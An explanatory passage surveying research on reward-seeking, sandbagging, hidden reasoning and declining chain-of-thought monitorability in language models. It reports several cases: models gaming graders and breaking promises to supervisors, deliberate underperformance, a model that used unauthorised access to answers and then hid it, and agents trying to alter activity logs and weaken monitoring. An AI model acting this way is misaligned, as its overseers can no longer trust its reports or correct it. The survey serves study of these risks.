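During training, an automatic grader usually scores a model's outputs. The model might learn to do the task well, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards good performance on the task.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task.

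The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that was meant to increase the model's abilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. Later versions also sided more with the grader on 14 programming tests where the disagreement was only about style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, a user asked for an odd number and the model gave an even one because it saw that the grader rewarded even numbers.

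Højmark and colleagues did not ask the models to justify answers, so they didn't measure c or s. A model that treats its checker as a grader would presumably write whatever argument the checker accepts, whether its answer is right or wrong. This would raise s most where the checker is weak. It might also raise c a little, by making arguments for right answers more presentable.

The 9% figure suggests that the effect could also work in the opposite direction. A model that believes its checker rewards admitting a gap in an argument may admit the gap, which lowers s. The model would be honest in this way only while it held that belief.

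The late version of o3 is not publicly available, and released models do get safety training. Some models also recognised the experiment as a test and chose whatever they thought its graders wanted, which could hide the tendency the researchers were trying to measure.

A model that aims to please a checker may still fail, especially when it has to argue against what it believes. Jones and colleagues' AI advisers made more false statements when they defended false answers, and Carro and colleagues' debaters won less often when they opposed their own views. However, false statements only help a checker who recognises them as false.

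### Hiding an ability

When a model gives no good argument for its answer, a user cannot easily tell whether it has none or is withholding one. Auditors face a similar problem when a model does badly on a test, because it may be sandbagging, which means concealing what it can do.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that these two models still had the ability. The other three did not hide any ability, but they had odd habits that could make them look suspicious. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

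After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, which is still slightly worse than guessing. Five models are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the first team was trying to defeat the auditors. But the result shows that experts with a lot of time can mistake an honest failure for a deliberate one.

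The models gave wrong answers to questions with clear right answers, so the experiment did not test withholding arguments. A model that withholds an argument may give the right answer and then defend it badly. Taylor and colleagues think sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended tasks, and writing an argument is usually more open-ended than answering a benchmark question. Withholding good arguments would lower c.

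Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a model held back a better answer without special prompting. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was apparently trying to hide how it had got the answers, not to make anyone disbelieve them. Its written reasoning revealed what it was doing.

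AI systems may be getting better at detecting sandbagging. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports results on a sandbagging-detection benchmark, with the threshold set so that 1.5% of innocent cases would raise an alarm. GPT-5.5 caught 18% of the sandbagging cases and GPT-6 Astra caught 73%, so an alarm from GPT-5.5 multiplied the odds of sandbagging by about 12, and one from Astra by about 49. Astra did worse than GPT-5.5 at detecting sabotaged training, though on only 36 cases.

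### Evidence that the model does not supply

The auditors' most useful method was to train a model on correct answers from another source. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Someone who wants to know what a failed argument means gains more from training the model to stop withholding arguments than from detecting that it withholds them. If the training works, c returns to its normal value, and it no longer matters whether the model was withholding arguments before.

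The method requires a demonstration from the same kind of task, since training on other tasks did not work. A developer could probably find a sound argument to demonstrate in school mathematics but might have none for an unsolved research problem. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

Researchers can also use a simple program called a probe to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the auditing game, probes correctly detected deception in one of the sandbagging models on many tests, but they also flagged honest models as deceptive.

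Wen and colleagues' probe detected bad programs with an AUROC of 0.993 when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the model that had become misleading through RLHF, the probe did little better than chance. Perhaps the first model had an internal signal that marked its programs as bad and the second did not. If so, probes may help with a model that knowingly gives a bad argument, but not with one that has learned to write persuasively.

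### Answers without written reasoning

Anyone who can read a reasoning model's chain of thought can compare it with the argument the model then gives. If the chain of thought contains a good proof and the reply contains a bad one, the model may be withholding the good one. This comparison works only if the model writes the good proof down.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a way to measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The researchers make the model answer immediately and find the tasks on which it succeeds half the time. The model's time horizon is how long those tasks typically take a person. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. According to the later study of Astra, its horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the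 37 benchmarks, so the researchers had to assume it would fail on a set of imaginary longer tasks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar conclusion using only mathematics problems. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that, without written working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could do this only for problems that would take the student six minutes.

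The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Astra were right when they had to answer without writing any reasoning.

| Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Visual pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

These results concern p, the probability, before anyone asks for an argument, that an answer is right. When GPT-5.5 answered one of the competition problems without showing its working, the answer was probably wrong, but an answer that Astra gives this way is probably right. A user who assumes that an answer without working is a guess will now often be mistaken.

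Astra also did better on competition mathematics when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 500, which gave no information about the problem. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, to almost 90%. The extra text probably let the model do more computation before answering. The text a model processes before answering therefore need not contain any of the reasons for its answer.

Unwritten reasoning doesn't raise s by itself, because a bad argument is no more likely to pass when the real reasoning is hidden. It could raise or lower c. If a model finds the answer first and writes an argument later, a mistake in the argument won't affect the answer, so more right answers may come with flawed arguments. But a model that can solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning can probably also write a better argument when asked. None of these tests required an argument afterwards,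 so they don't show which effect is larger.

### Control over what the model writes

A model that writes out its reasoning might still omit the part it wants to hide. Earlier research by OpenAI suggested that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined with more training after the initial stage and with longer reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning did not make monitoring much harder.

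A more recent paper, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), is less reassuring. It reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, and that better initial training and some design changes improve its ability to reason without writing. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

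AISI's tests suggest the same. Its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, but they still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. A model that needs very long written reasoning to find a proof would therefore probably have trouble hiding that it had found one, though a short proof would be easier to hide.

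Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In 96% of episodes in one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching.

Values of c and s from a test may therefore be wrong for ordinary use. If a model justifies fewer of its right answers in ordinary use than it did in the test, a user who relies on the test values will give too much weight to its failures to justify an answer.

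### What people have seen in ordinary use

Wen and colleagues' experiment is the closest of these to ordinary practice, because they used a standard training method and did not try to make the model misleading. The evaluators' short time limits probably made errors easier to miss, though many users spend even less time checking an answer.

OpenAI told Mills (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026) that the released version of Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was unintentional. Astra's documentation, which The Stack quotes, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well its chain of thought can be monitored. Missing reasoning may therefore be a side effect of how Astra was built, and is not in itself a sign that the model is hiding something.

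Some evidence of deliberate misbehaviour comes from outside constructed tests. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their written reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

Jordan Taylor, first author of the sandbagging study, gave a fairly hopeful personal assessment alongside an AISI report in May 2026, before Astra's release. Taylor wrote that when AI systems deliberately do bad things, people can usually catch them, either by monitoring their reasoning or because the systems admit it. In December, AISI still considered monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning, but saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself.

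AISI used explicit instructions to test models' control over their written reasoning, and gave no figures for how often models leave things out without being told to. A user who suspects a model is withholding an argument therefore has to guess how much to lower c.
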